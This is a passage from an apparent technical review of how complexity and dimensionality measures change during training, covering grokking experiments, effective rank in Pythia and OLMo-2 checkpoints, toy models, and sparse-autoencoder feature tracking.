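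Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a power law to the onset time of grokking across 384 configurations of small networks. The fitted onset time is inversely proportional to the amount of data to the power 2.04, weight decay to the power 0.64, the learning rate to the power 0.50 and width to the power 0.27. Doubling the data thus makes the network generalise about four times sooner. Halving the learning rate multiplies the delay by about 1.4, whereas it would double the delay if the learning rate changed only the speed of training. The law accounts for 73% of the variation, though, and it relates the onset to the experiment's settings without describing how complexity grows within a run.

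### The algorithmic complexity of the weights

No general method can compute *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, so researchers estimate it. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* introduces a method called QuBD, which works as follows:

1. Round every weight to one of 256 levels, so that it becomes an eight-digit binary number.
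2. Collect the first digits of all the weights into one grid of zeros and ones, the second digits into another, and so on.
3. Cut each grid into blocks of four by four, and look up the complexity of each block in a precomputed table. The table rests on simulations of very many small computing machines, and assigns low complexity to blocks that the machines produce often.
4. Add up the complexities, counting each distinct block once and adding only the logarithm of the number of times it occurs.
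5. Divide the total by the total for random weights.

A result near 100% means the weights look random. For fully connected networks trained on FashionMNIST, the estimate fell as the number of training images increased and test accuracy improved. In the largest network, with 13.7 million weights, it fell to about 5% of its starting value. In one run, it rose again once overfitting began.

The grokking experiment used addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs for training and three random seeds. Training error reached zero within a few epochs, but the validation loss took about 1,000 epochs to do so. The complexity estimate stayed high until the validation loss reached zero, then fell and kept falling.

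These results are better evidence for the direction of change than for its size, because a few extreme weights can strongly affect how all the others are rounded. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1 and use all 256 levels. If a single weight grows to 100, the levels must cover a range of 101, and all the other weights fall into the lowest six. The network then looks much simpler, although only one weight has changed. QuBD limits this effect by clipping extreme weights, but its estimates depend on how many are clipped. For the first binary digits of 100 trained image networks, the median estimate was 89% when the most extreme 0.1% of weights were clipped, 78% with 0.01%, and 35% with no clipping.

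The complexity measure in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* rises during memorisation and then falls. The method simplifies the weights while keeping the loss within a set tolerance, then compresses them. An untrained network does no better than guessing, and neither does a network with all its weights at zero, so a very short description is enough at the start. Memorising the answers requires a longer description, and learning a general rule shortens it again. QuBD, by contrast, counts the randomness of the initial weights as complexity, so its curve starts high. When DeMoss and colleagues trained networks without regularisation, complexity rose during memorisation and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

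### How simple weights can produce rich representations

The known solution to modular addition shows why the weights can become simpler while the representations spread over more dimensions. Kam and colleagues prove that if a network uses every frequency with equal strength, the p numbers form a *regular simplex*, in which every point is equally far from every other. With p = 47, the points spread evenly over 46 dimensions, so effective rank and participation ratio are both 46, the highest value possible for 47 points. Yet a short formula generates all the coordinates of each number n, which are the cosine and sine of 2πkn/p for k from 1 to 23.

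Suppose that each number starts with a random vector of 128 activations. By Amin's formula for small samples, the participation ratio is about 34, and no short description reproduces the 6,016 random values. A network that moved from these vectors to the exact solution would raise its participation ratio from 34 to 46, while the algorithmic complexity of its weights would fall sharply. This comparison is an illustration, not a measured training run. The spectral counts depend on how many directions the vectors fill, and vectors with a short description, and so low algorithmic complexity, can fill many. The fall in Pythia's weight complexity is therefore compatible with the expansion of its representations, but modular addition cannot establish that the same mechanism operates in Pythia.

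A network can use just some of the frequencies. If it uses three, all equally strong, the numbers occupy only six dimensions, and both the weights and the representations are simple.

### Compression after generalisation

The representations measured in grokking networks usually lose dimensions. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, a weight matrix whose rows are the vectors that represent the numbers. The networks learned addition modulo 59 over 200,000 steps, and each set of runs held the overall size of the weights at a different value.

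In the runs that generalised fastest, the effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90%, and about 7 at the end. In the slowest, it fell from about 10 to about 4. Compression took a median of 18,000 steps after generalisation, about as long as generalisation had taken. Measuring the rank only at the moment of grokking would overstate its final value by a factor of three to five. The participation ratio also fell, and the rank fell in runs without fixed weight sizes and on a parity task, where it went from 23 to 3.

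The size of the weights strongly affected when a network generalised (rank correlation 0.85) but hardly affected when compression finished (0.29). If weight size had only changed the speed of a single learning process, both times would have shifted by the same factor. The difference suggests that generalisation and compression are partly separate processes. The evidence is limited, however, because the correlation for compression time was 0.95 in a smaller set of runs and dropped to 0.29 when Truong added more settings.

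The architecture also affects the delay. In a transformer without layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, 87% of the compression was complete when the network generalised. Adding layer normalisation and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%, though Truong used few random seeds for the comparison. In some runs the rank stayed at about 22 for a long time after grokking and then collapsed to about 4, so compression may resume even after the rank has levelled off.

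In other measurements, the collapse comes closer to generalisation. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) measured hidden layers instead of the embedding and found that their effective dimensionality stayed high for most of training, then collapsed near the transition, most strongly in the deepest layer. In models trained with its own intervention, GeomDR, dimensionality had halved after about 2,300 steps, and grokking followed at about 6,800. Compression can therefore come before or after generalisation, depending on the layer and the training method. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) notes that when the rank falls after both memorisation and the rise in test accuracy, timing alone cannot show which of the two it is linked to.

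Representations can become simpler in dimension while gaining structure. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses persistent homology, a method that connects nearby points at increasing distances and records which holes persist over a wide range of distances. For addition modulo 197, one such hole, a loop, appeared in the learned representations after grokking, giving them the circular arrangement that the task requires, while their local intrinsic dimension fell.

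### Where intrinsic dimension is undefined

Local intrinsic dimension appears to be a good indicator of grokking. *Less is More* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition with different amounts of data. The average local dimension of its last layer dropped in the runs that grokked. Two runs trained on 10% and 15% of the input pairs did not generalise, and in these the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat.

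Kam and colleagues show, however, that such a number may not be a dimension. In the exact solution, adding 1 to every number rotates the set of points onto itself. A set generated from a single point by a group of distance-preserving moves is called a *group orbit*. Every point on a finite group orbit has the same surroundings, so the ratio of the distances to its two nearest neighbours, which the two-nearest-neighbour method uses to estimate dimension, is the same everywhere. In the solution to modular addition, n − k and n + k are equally far from n for every k, so this ratio is exactly 1. Its logarithm is 0, and the slope that should give the dimension is 0 divided by 0.

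Adding a little noise makes the calculation possible, but the result is not meaningful. Kam and colleagues added random noise to the exact solution for p = 47 with one frequency, and to points drawn from a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with dimension 2.

| Size of the noise | Estimate for the group orbit | Estimate for the torus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65 | 2.07 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3.75 |

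For small noise, the estimated dimension of the orbit is inversely proportional to the size of the noise, so it can take almost any value, including a plausible one, depending on the noise level. The small number of points does not explain this, because 47 points from a torus, which has dimension 2, gave an average estimate of 2.01. In a trained network with 64 hidden neurons and perfect test accuracy, the method estimated 68 dimensions for embeddings in a 64-dimensional space.

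The proof covers the two-nearest-neighbour method on exact, finite orbits, and a transformer's hidden states may be arranged differently. The proof also does not readily explain the drop in *Less is More*, because the estimate would rise as a network settled more precisely onto an orbit. But it does mean that before treating the estimate as a dimension, a researcher should check whether the distance ratios vary as the method assumes and whether the estimate stays stable when the size of the added noise changes.

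Kam and colleagues found a similar problem with a fitted exponent. One theory of neural scaling predicts that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Kam and colleagues varied the width of their networks for eight values of p between 23 and 113 and fitted a power law for each. The exponents ranged from 2.87 to 4.20 and increased by about half from the smallest p to the largest, which the theory does not explain. An exponential decline towards a floor fitted much better, with R² between 0.982 and 0.995, compared with 0.857 to 0.906 for a power law with a floor. These curves show how the loss after training depends on width, so they do not rule out a power law for complexity over training time. But they show that an exponent that looks well established at one problem size can change at another.

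Even the number of frequencies a network uses, the natural measure of complexity for this task, was misleading. The participation ratio of the frequencies correlated closely with the loss at p = 47, but across all values of p, networks with a ratio of about 20 had losses that differed by a factor of up to 2,500. A model in which each neuron is assigned a random frequency explained about 91% of the variation in the ratio, so wider networks used more frequencies largely because they had more neurons.

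## Checkpoints of large language models

Nobody knows the correct representation of ordinary text, so researchers who study large language models track the general shape of the cloud of representations across checkpoints. Li and colleagues did this in the most detail and found that effective rank falls, rises and falls again. Other researchers have found the rise and the later fall with different measures and models, but some measures taken from the same checkpoints change in only one direction.

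### Three periods in Pythia and OLMo-2

Li and colleagues measured Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion and 7 billion. The OLMo-2 runs cover about 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as a Pythia run. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model, took the last layer's representation of each text's last token, and computed the effective rank and the spectral exponent from these representations.

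The first period, called "warmup", is short. Effective rank collapses and the spectral exponent rises, so a few directions carry most of the variance. The models make little use of context at this point. The OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from step 1,000 produces repetitive text with little relation to the prompt, whereas the one from step 920,000 writes coherently. In the "entropy-seeking" period that follows, effective rank grows two- to threefold and the exponent falls. In the "compression-seeking" period, effective rank falls and the exponent rises again. The last two names describe only how the two measures change, not any aim of the models.

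Effective rank can fall even when no direction loses variance. For example, if ten directions each have variance 1 and one of them grows to 10 while the others stay the same, the effective rank falls from 10 to 5.7. Li and colleagues describe the late contraction as preserving variance along the dominant directions while shrinking the others. However, neither of their measures depends on the overall scale of the activations, so growth of the dominant directions alone could produce the same values.

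The periods came in the same order when the sample, text or layer was changed, as described earlier, and also in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. But agreement between the Pythia models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models of all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order.

The number of periods may not always be three. In OLMo-2 7B, Li and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and contraction late in training. They also report that when they fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, more pretraining was associated with a higher effective rank. Pythia runs may be too short to show what comes after the first contraction.

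### The learning rate and the opening collapse

The opening collapse coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its maximum. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) lists a warm-up of 3 billion tokens, or about 1,430 steps, for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. If the learning rate rises linearly, its running total grows with the square of the step number. The total then quadruples between steps 256 and 512, whereas after the warm-up, doubling the number of steps eventually only doubles it.

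This can bend a curve on a log-log plot. If a proxy falls as the sum to the power −0.5, it falls as t^(−1) during the warm-up and approaches t^(−0.5) afterwards, with no change in what the network learns. But if the learning rate affected only the speed of learning, it couldn't turn a fall into a rise, because the sum never decreases. The turn would then have to come from the course of learning itself, which a high learning rate may also change. Training the same model with warm-ups of different lengths would show whether the turn moves with the end of the warm-up, but Li and colleagues worked with published checkpoints and could not vary the warm-up.

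Song and colleagues place a boundary between steps 256 and 512 of Pythia-1.4B's training, which also falls inside the warm-up if this model used the same schedule as the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They describe each document at each layer by two numbers. The first is the participation ratio of its token representations, which they call the document dimension. The second is the squared distance between the document's average representation and that of the other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. In eight trained models from five families, these pairs of numbers enter the same small region within the first few layers and stay there. The deeper layers of Pythia-1.4B had hardly reached this region at step 256 but mostly occupied it at step 512.

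The share of states inside a region can jump even when the states move gradually. If they form a tight cluster that drifts steadily, nearly all of them cross the border within a short time. Position can also be misleading, because the Pythia model's deep-layer states already lie in the region at step 0, before training.

Song and colleagues therefore also measured how the states move. They modelled the movement from one layer to the next as the sum of a fixed fraction of the previous movement, a pull that depends only on position, and noise. The fraction, which they call the inertia coefficient, is about 0.29 in untrained networks and about 0 in trained ones. In Pythia-1.4B it dropped abruptly to near 0 between training steps 256 and 512. This drop makes it more likely that the transition is real, because the coefficient does not depend on where they drew the border. A third quantity, the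 rate at which neighbouring paths draw together, became positive after the transition but did not jump.

The transition happens on a different time scale from the long rise and fall that Li and colleagues describe. Song and colleagues did find that the document dimension dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training, and they note the resemblance. But their phase boundary lies in the early part of this curve, so it does not show whether the later contraction begins abruptly.

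### A few very large activations

In trained language models, some tokens, often the first ones in a text, have a few activations far larger than all the others. These *massive activations* can dominate a covariance matrix. Suppose representations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and one token in 1,000 also has an activation of 1,000 in another direction, where all other tokens have an activation of 0. That direction has a variance of about 999. The effective rank falls from 100 to about 2.1 and the participation ratio to about 1.2, although 999 of every 1,000 representations are unchanged. If massive activations grew during training, they alone could make the representations appear to contract.

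Li and colleagues measure only the last token, which avoids the start of the text, where tokens with massive activations are common. Song and colleagues excluded such tokens more directly. They removed the first 16 positions and the last one, and then every token whose representation was more than eight times as long as the median. The document dimension still fell, recovered and fell again late in training, so massive activations are not needed to produce this pattern in Pythia-1.4B. However, tokens just below the threshold could still strongly influence the participation ratio.

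In the deletion test by Li and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B's score on SciQ fell from 0.896 to 0.202 when the model kept only its ten strongest directions. That is no better than guessing, which would score 0.25 because SciQ questions have four answer options. Keeping the top 50 gave only 0.327. Without those 50, the model scored 0.906, slightly more than when it was intact. The other five models tested behaved similarly. For example, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.970 when intact, 0.155 with only its top ten directions, and 0.970 with all but the top 50.

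Keeping only ten directions gives the output layer a kind of input it never received in training, so a score at the level of guessing doesn't prove that those directions contain no information. The result without the top directions is more convincing. It shows that the model doesn't need them for this task, even though they contribute most to the variance and so can lower effective rank as they grow. A contraction of the spectrum therefore doesn't necessarily mean that usable information is lost.

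Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They trained linear readouts to recover facts, such as a person's occupation, from the representations of Pythia-1.4B and of Mamba, a language model without attention. A single direction dominates the variance in Pythia, while the variance in Mamba is spread much more evenly. Removing the strongest directions still reduced the readouts' accuracy by similar amounts in both models.

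### Short phrases, science questions and trivia

Li and colleagues link each period to what the models can do. They measure memorisation as the rank correlation between the probabilities that the Pythia models and an *∞-gram model* assign to the answers to questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The ∞-gram model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On these questions, that run was at most five tokens long in about 89% of cases, so the method mostly reflects short phrases.

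In Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the memorisation score rose as effective rank expanded, peaked near the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ improved during both the expansion and the contraction that followed. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until about the time the memorisation score stopped rising, then rose steeply, mostly during the contraction. Li and colleagues conclude that the models first learn the statistics of short phrases and later learn to combine information over longer stretches of text.

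The timing fits this account, but it also fits others. Trivia answers are often rare names, and a model may need more training to learn rare facts, however long the context. The steepness may also come partly from the scoring, which can make a gradual improvement in the model look sudden. If an answer consists of three tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.13 to 0.73, assuming the three are independent.

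Li and colleagues also correlated SciQ accuracy with the spectrum across checkpoints. For the five Pythia models, the correlation with effective rank ranged from −0.64 to −0.89, and the correlation with the spectral exponent ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. For OLMo-2 1B, the correlations were −0.62 and 0.54. The relation changes sign during the run, since accuracy also improved while effective rank was growing. The overall correlations, which taken alone suggest that a more compact representation goes with better answers, therefore depend on the mix of checkpoints from the expansion and the contraction.

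Any two quantities that trend steadily over a single training run will correlate, and neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent, so the very small p-values for these correlations overstate the evidence. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

Training after pretraining can raise or lower effective rank. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that AI2 built from Llama 3.1 in three rounds of training. It rose steadily in the first two rounds, when the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell steadily in the third round, which used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as rewards for correct solutions to mathematics problems.

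After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the answers, which would match the lower effective rank. More training evidently doesn't always change complexity in the same direction. But the three rounds of training differed in data and method and came in a fixed order, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the changes in complexity.

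### A toy model with the same three periods

To explain the periods, Li and colleagues analysed a small model with a linear layer that produces features, a second linear layer that turns them into logits, and a softmax. The model sorts inputs into a few classes, which stand for the possible next tokens. Some classes are more frequent than others, and there are too few features to give each class its own independent direction.

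At first, the frequent classes separate and the two layers begin to use the same directions. The features then spread out as the model grows more confident about the frequent classes, and effective rank rises. Finally, the rare classes separate. Because no free directions remain, the model encodes them largely along the strongest existing directions, and effective rank falls.

The mathematics describes the singular values σ_i of the matrix of features, whose squares are proportional to the variances if one ignores centring. Under suitable starting conditions, each grows according to

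dσ_i/dt = η · g_i · σ_i

where η is the learning rate and g_i measures how far the current prediction errors line up with direction i. Strong directions therefore gain more in absolute terms, which Li and colleagues call a selection bias.

Growth in proportion to size is not enough to produce a contraction. If g_i is the same for every direction, all the singular values grow by the same factor and the effective rank stays constant. Suppose two singular values are 2 and 1, so that the directions have 80% and 20% of the variance and the effective rank is 1.65. Doubling both values leaves the shares and the effective rank unchanged. If the first triples while the second doubles, the shares become 90% and 10%, and the effective rank falls to 1.38. A contraction therefore requires errors that make g_i larger for the stronger direction. This happened in the simulation, where the larger singular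 value grew faster than the smaller one after about 200 steps.

Li and colleagues repeated the simulation, removing one supposed cause at a time. When all classes were equally frequent, effective rank kept growing and never contracted. The same happened with three features for four classes. Three features are enough because adding a constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only three independent differences matter. When squared error replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, effective rank rose and quickly levelled off.

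Language models meet the conditions for a contraction. Some tokens are far more common than others, and Pythia-2.8B, for example, has only 2,560 activations per layer to distinguish 50,257 tokens. The controls show that the toy model contracts only under these conditions, but they don't show what causes the contraction in a transformer. The analysis assumes linear features and inputs so different that learning one never affects the prediction for another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for text.

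The toy model also helps decide whether the three periods are separate stages or changes of speed, because it passes through all three under the same gradient descent equations. The periods do differ in what the model learns, since it learns frequent classes before rare ones, but they do not require three kinds of learning.

### Other measures on released checkpoints

Razzhigaev and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined in Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and several sizes of Bloom, a multilingual model. They applied the two-nearest-neighbour method to text from Wikipedia and averaged the results over all layers. Two other estimators based on nearby points gave correlated results for some of the models.

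The models Razzhigaev and colleagues studied had warm-ups of quite different lengths. Bloom's lasted 375 million of 341 billion training tokens, Pythia's 3 billion of 300 billion, and TinyLlama's 4 billion of 3 trillion. They found no correlation between the warm-up and the rise and fall of the dimension, which is evidence against the idea that the learning-rate schedule produces the whole pattern. They do not report the opening collapse, so their finding doesn't settle whether the schedule causes it.

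Intrinsic dimension and effective rank need not change together. Lee and colleagues found that in trained models, a linear count of dimensions tracks how compressible the text is, while intrinsic dimension does not. It is therefore informative that both measures rise and fall over training, although Schulte's objections to the usual estimators of intrinsic dimension apply here too.

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) divide training differently. They studied models with about 7 billion parameters, including OLMo-2 and the Japanese-English model LLM-jp. At each checkpoint, they used the model's activations for descriptions of film scenes to predict the brain activity of people who watched the films in a scanner. They also tested the model on standard benchmarks.

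The brain predictions became much more accurate and the benchmark scores surged after about 1 to 10 billion training tokens. Between about 10 and 300 billion tokens, the brain predictions became less accurate and the benchmark scores stopped improving. After that, the benchmark scores rose sharply and the brain predictions improved slightly. These changes appeared only in languages the model had learned well, which were English and Japanese for LLM-jp but only English for OLMo-2.

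In OLMo-2, the intrinsic dimension of the activations closely followed the rise and fall in the accuracy of the brain predictions, but diverged from it in the third period. The activations were similar at checkpoints within a period and changed substantially between periods. Comparing activations between checkpoints could reveal a reorganisation that leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

There is some doubt about how sharp the boundaries are. Nakagi and colleagues focused on the layers that changed most between checkpoints, though they report similar results in neighbouring layers. They had only 18 to 28 checkpoints per model, and only LLM-jp had any from the first billion tokens. Pythia training runs end at 300 billion tokens, just where the third period begins, so one cannot check for the same sequence in Pythia models.

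Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the shape of the curve depends on the measure even when the checkpoints and texts are the same. They collected about 500,000 token representations from each layer of Pythia-1.4B. Effective rank first increased and then decreased. But the share of variance in the strongest direction moved steadily towards its final value and largely settled within the first quarter of training. So did IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is spread equally over all directions.

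Unlike Li and colleagues, they computed effective rank from the entropy of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, and used all tokens instead of the last one. Taking square roots gives more weight to weak directions. In the earlier example with one share of 0.7 and six of 0.05, the effective rank is 3.15 when computed from the variances and 5.87 from the singular values. The measurements therefore confirm the rise and fall under a different definition, but the two studies' values are not comparable.

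The variance along the strongest direction can grow steadily while effective rank rises and then falls, if the remaining variance first spreads across more directions and then concentrates in fewer. The numbers in this table were made up for illustration, with effective rank computed from the variances.

| Share of the strongest direction | Effective rank of the rest | Effective rank overall |
|---|---|---|
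| 0.3 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured the share of the strongest direction, which they call anisotropy. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B it grew and then stabilised, as in the first column. This steady trend alone gives no reason to divide training into an expansion and a contraction.

Local structure settles earlier still. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared tokens' nearest neighbours in Pythia and Mamba. After 5,000 steps, or about 4% of Pythia's training, its neighbours already matched those in the fully trained Mamba about as closely as they ever would. Much of the later change in the global spectrum must therefore have occurred with little change in which tokens lie close together. It is unknown whether Mamba's representations expand and contract during training, because it has no public training checkpoints.

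### A model trained from scratch

Most of this evidence comes from the same few model families, with Pythia appearing in four of the studies and OLMo-2 in two. A new training run with another architecture and other data is therefore more informative than another measurement of Pythia. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four transformers with 254 million parameters each, based on the Qwen3 architecture, on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One started from random weights, and the other three first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data (nested brackets, simple algorithms such as sorting, or formal logical proofs).

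Cheng and colleagues applied the same two measures as Li and colleagues to the representations of the last token in each of 15,000 texts. Effective rank rose early and later fell, while the spectral exponent fell and then rose. These reversals came at different times in different layers. They did not report an initial collapse, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, so a short collapse could have ended before the first checkpoint.

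The type of symbolic data affected how far the representations contracted. In the late period, the network that had started with logic had the lowest effective rank and, in the middle and upper layers, the highest spectral exponent. Its representations thus contracted further than those of the other networks, though not clearly earlier or later. The loss alone would not have shown this difference. The networks that had started with logic and with brackets both reached a perplexity of 11.07, which means they had the same average prediction loss on new text. But on a set of 17 language tasks, the logic network averaged 87.4% and the bracket network 80.3%, compared with 77.3% for the network with a random start.

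This is closer to an experiment on complexity than any correlation between checkpoints, because Cheng and colleagues changed the starting weights and kept the later training data the same. It still doesn't show that contraction causes better performance, since training on logic may have caused both separately. The choice of tasks also favours symbolic training, because they kept only tasks on which at least one of the three symbolically trained networks reached 80%. Each condition had only one full run. Three shorter runs per condition, of 10 billion tokens each, gave consistent similarities between layers, but the text includes no such check for effective rank.

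When 40% of the weights were set to zero, the logic-trained network also lost less accuracy than the randomly initialized one, with an average drop of 14.4% compared with 24.7%. Its skills seem to have depended on fewer weights, as one might expect from a more compact representation. However, the drop was 22.0% for the bracket-trained network and 31.6% for the one trained on algorithms, so symbolic training does not always have this effect.

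### Whether the curves follow a power law

None of these six studies fits a power law to how a proxy changes during training. Li and colleagues fit one at every checkpoint, but it describes how variance falls from one direction to the next. Its exponent rises, falls and rises again over the run.

A power law either only rises or only falls, so a single one cannot describe a curve that reverses. Adding a constant, such as a final value that the curve approaches, only shifts the power law up or down. Some measurements in this table therefore rule out a single power law for the whole run, while the others do not.

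| Study | Measure | Course during training | Single power law for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank, last token | Falls, rises, falls | Ruled out |
| Song and colleagues | Participation ratio within a document | Falls, rises, falls | Ruled out |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Rises, falls | Ruled out |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Share of the strongest direction | Rises, levels off | Possible only as an approach to a limit |
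| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Effective rank, all tokens | Rises, falls | Ruled out |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | IsoScore | Moves in one direction, levels off | Possible only as an approach to a limit |
| Cheng and colleagues | Effective rank, last token | Rises, falls | Ruled out |

One smooth formula can still describe a trend that reverses. For example, the difference of two power laws y = 10·t^0.5 − 0.1·t rises from 90 at step 100 to 250 at step 2,500, then falls to 160 at step 6,400. The same formula applies at every step. But it has four adjustable constants, while a single power law has two, so a good fit would be weaker evidence for it.

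A researcher could instead fit a power law to the expansion alone. If effective rank tripled while the number of steps grew thirtyfold, the growth exponent would be about 0.32. The exponent would depend on where the fitted segment began and ended. The slope is zero at each turning point, so including more of the flat ends would lower the exponent.

The expansion is also rather small for distinguishing a power law from logarithmic growth. If a quantity triples during training, then halfway along the logarithmic time axis it has grown by a factor of 1.73 under a power law and 2 under logarithmic growth, a difference of 15%. If it doubles, the difference is only 6%. Sampling error can be much smaller than this. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz repeated their measurement of the finished Pythia-1.4B with five different samples of text, effective rank varied by only about 0.13% on average. The larger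 uncertainty is how much the curve would differ if the model were trained again, which cannot be measured from the checkpoints of a single run.

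## Counting learned features and learned tokens

Effective rank describes the overall shape of a cloud of representations, but not what the model has learned. A more direct proxy for complexity would be the number of separate things the model has learned by a given step, which grows as a power law in many of the solvable models. To approximate this number in real language models, some researchers track features inside the network, and others record when the model learns to predict individual tokens.

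### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A *feature* here is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as being a plural noun. With superposition, a layer with two activations can hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, that are easy to distinguish as long as only one is active at a time. The effective rank of this layer cannot exceed 2, so counting features can show complexity that the spectral measures miss.

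A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use a standard version. Its list of candidate features is called a dictionary, and it processes a representation x as follows:

1. For each entry i in the dictionary, it computes how strongly the feature is active: f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i).
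2. It rebuilds the representation by adding up the directions d_i of the active features: x̂ = c + Σ f_i·d_i.
3. Training adjusts w, b, c and d to lower the sum ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i.

The first term of this sum rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers choose the number of dictionary entries before training. After training, they read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label.

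### Following a feature from checkpoint to checkpoint

If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, feature 12 in one has no connection to feature 12 in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that matching features afterwards is prone to error, because autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. Some apparent changes in the model would then be differences between autoencoders.

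Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each autoencoder from the one they trained on the previous checkpoint. The new autoencoder then needs less than a twentieth of the usual training, and each feature keeps the same index, although its meaning may change.

A *crosscoder* is an autoencoder with one dictionary for several sets of activations. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. They run the same text through every checkpoint θ and combine the resulting activations a^θ into a single set of feature strengths, from which they rebuild the activations of each checkpoint separately:

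f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ·a^θ(x) + b_enc)

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ·f(x) + b_dec^θ

Here σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. A feature has the same strength f_i(x) at every checkpoint, but it has a separate decoder vector at each one, which gives its direction there. If the feature is absent at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks its decoder vector there towards zero. The length of this vector, called the *decoder norm*, therefore measures how present the feature is.

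To check this, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect each feature directly from the activations at each checkpoint. The correlation between a probe's error and the decoder norm averaged −0.87, so features with larger norms were easier for the probes to detect. The sparsity penalty may still suppress a feature while it is weak, which would make it seem to appear later and more abruptly than it did.

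The two methods could show the same change differently. Suppose a feature that responds to the word "man" gradually broadens to cover all words for people. Xu and colleagues carry each feature over to the next checkpoint, so their method could show one feature whose meaning changes. A crosscoder requires a feature to respond to the same inputs throughout, so it could show one feature fading and another appearing.

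### When features appear

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Features that exist in the random starting network weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Most other features, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, begin to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually, and peak at widely different times.

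The start around step 1,000 looks like a stage boundary, and Ge and colleagues propose a "statistical learning phase" before it and a "feature learning phase" after it. The two phases differ in what the model learns, not only in how fast it learns. In the first phase, the models' predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in ordinary text, and the training loss came close to the lowest value a model can reach with these frequencies alone.

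But the boundary may be specific to the middle layers. To predict the next token from pair frequencies, a model needs only the current token, which a random network already passes on. The model may therefore not need new features in the middle layers. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from the start. The boundary also falls within the learning-rate warm-up, if these models used the same schedule as Pythia-2.8B.

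Ge and colleagues also found that, for most emergent features, the feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. This is weaker evidence of a reorganisation than it seems, because an emergent feature's decoder vector is very short before the feature forms, so its direction at that point may be mostly noise.

The decoder vectors also provide a measure of how many dimensions the features fill. Ge and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

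D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i·d_j)²

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally long features that point the same way have 1/2 each. For the three features spaced 120 degrees apart, each has 2/3, and the total of 2 is the number of dimensions they share. In both Pythia models, the total fell and then rose around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the layer's 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues describe no later contraction like the one in effective rank, but they measured a middle layer instead of the last one, and their total does not depend on how often each feature is active.

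More complex features tend to appear later in training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated pair of tokens and help predict its second member appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and the time of its peak was 0.31, so rated complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in peak time.

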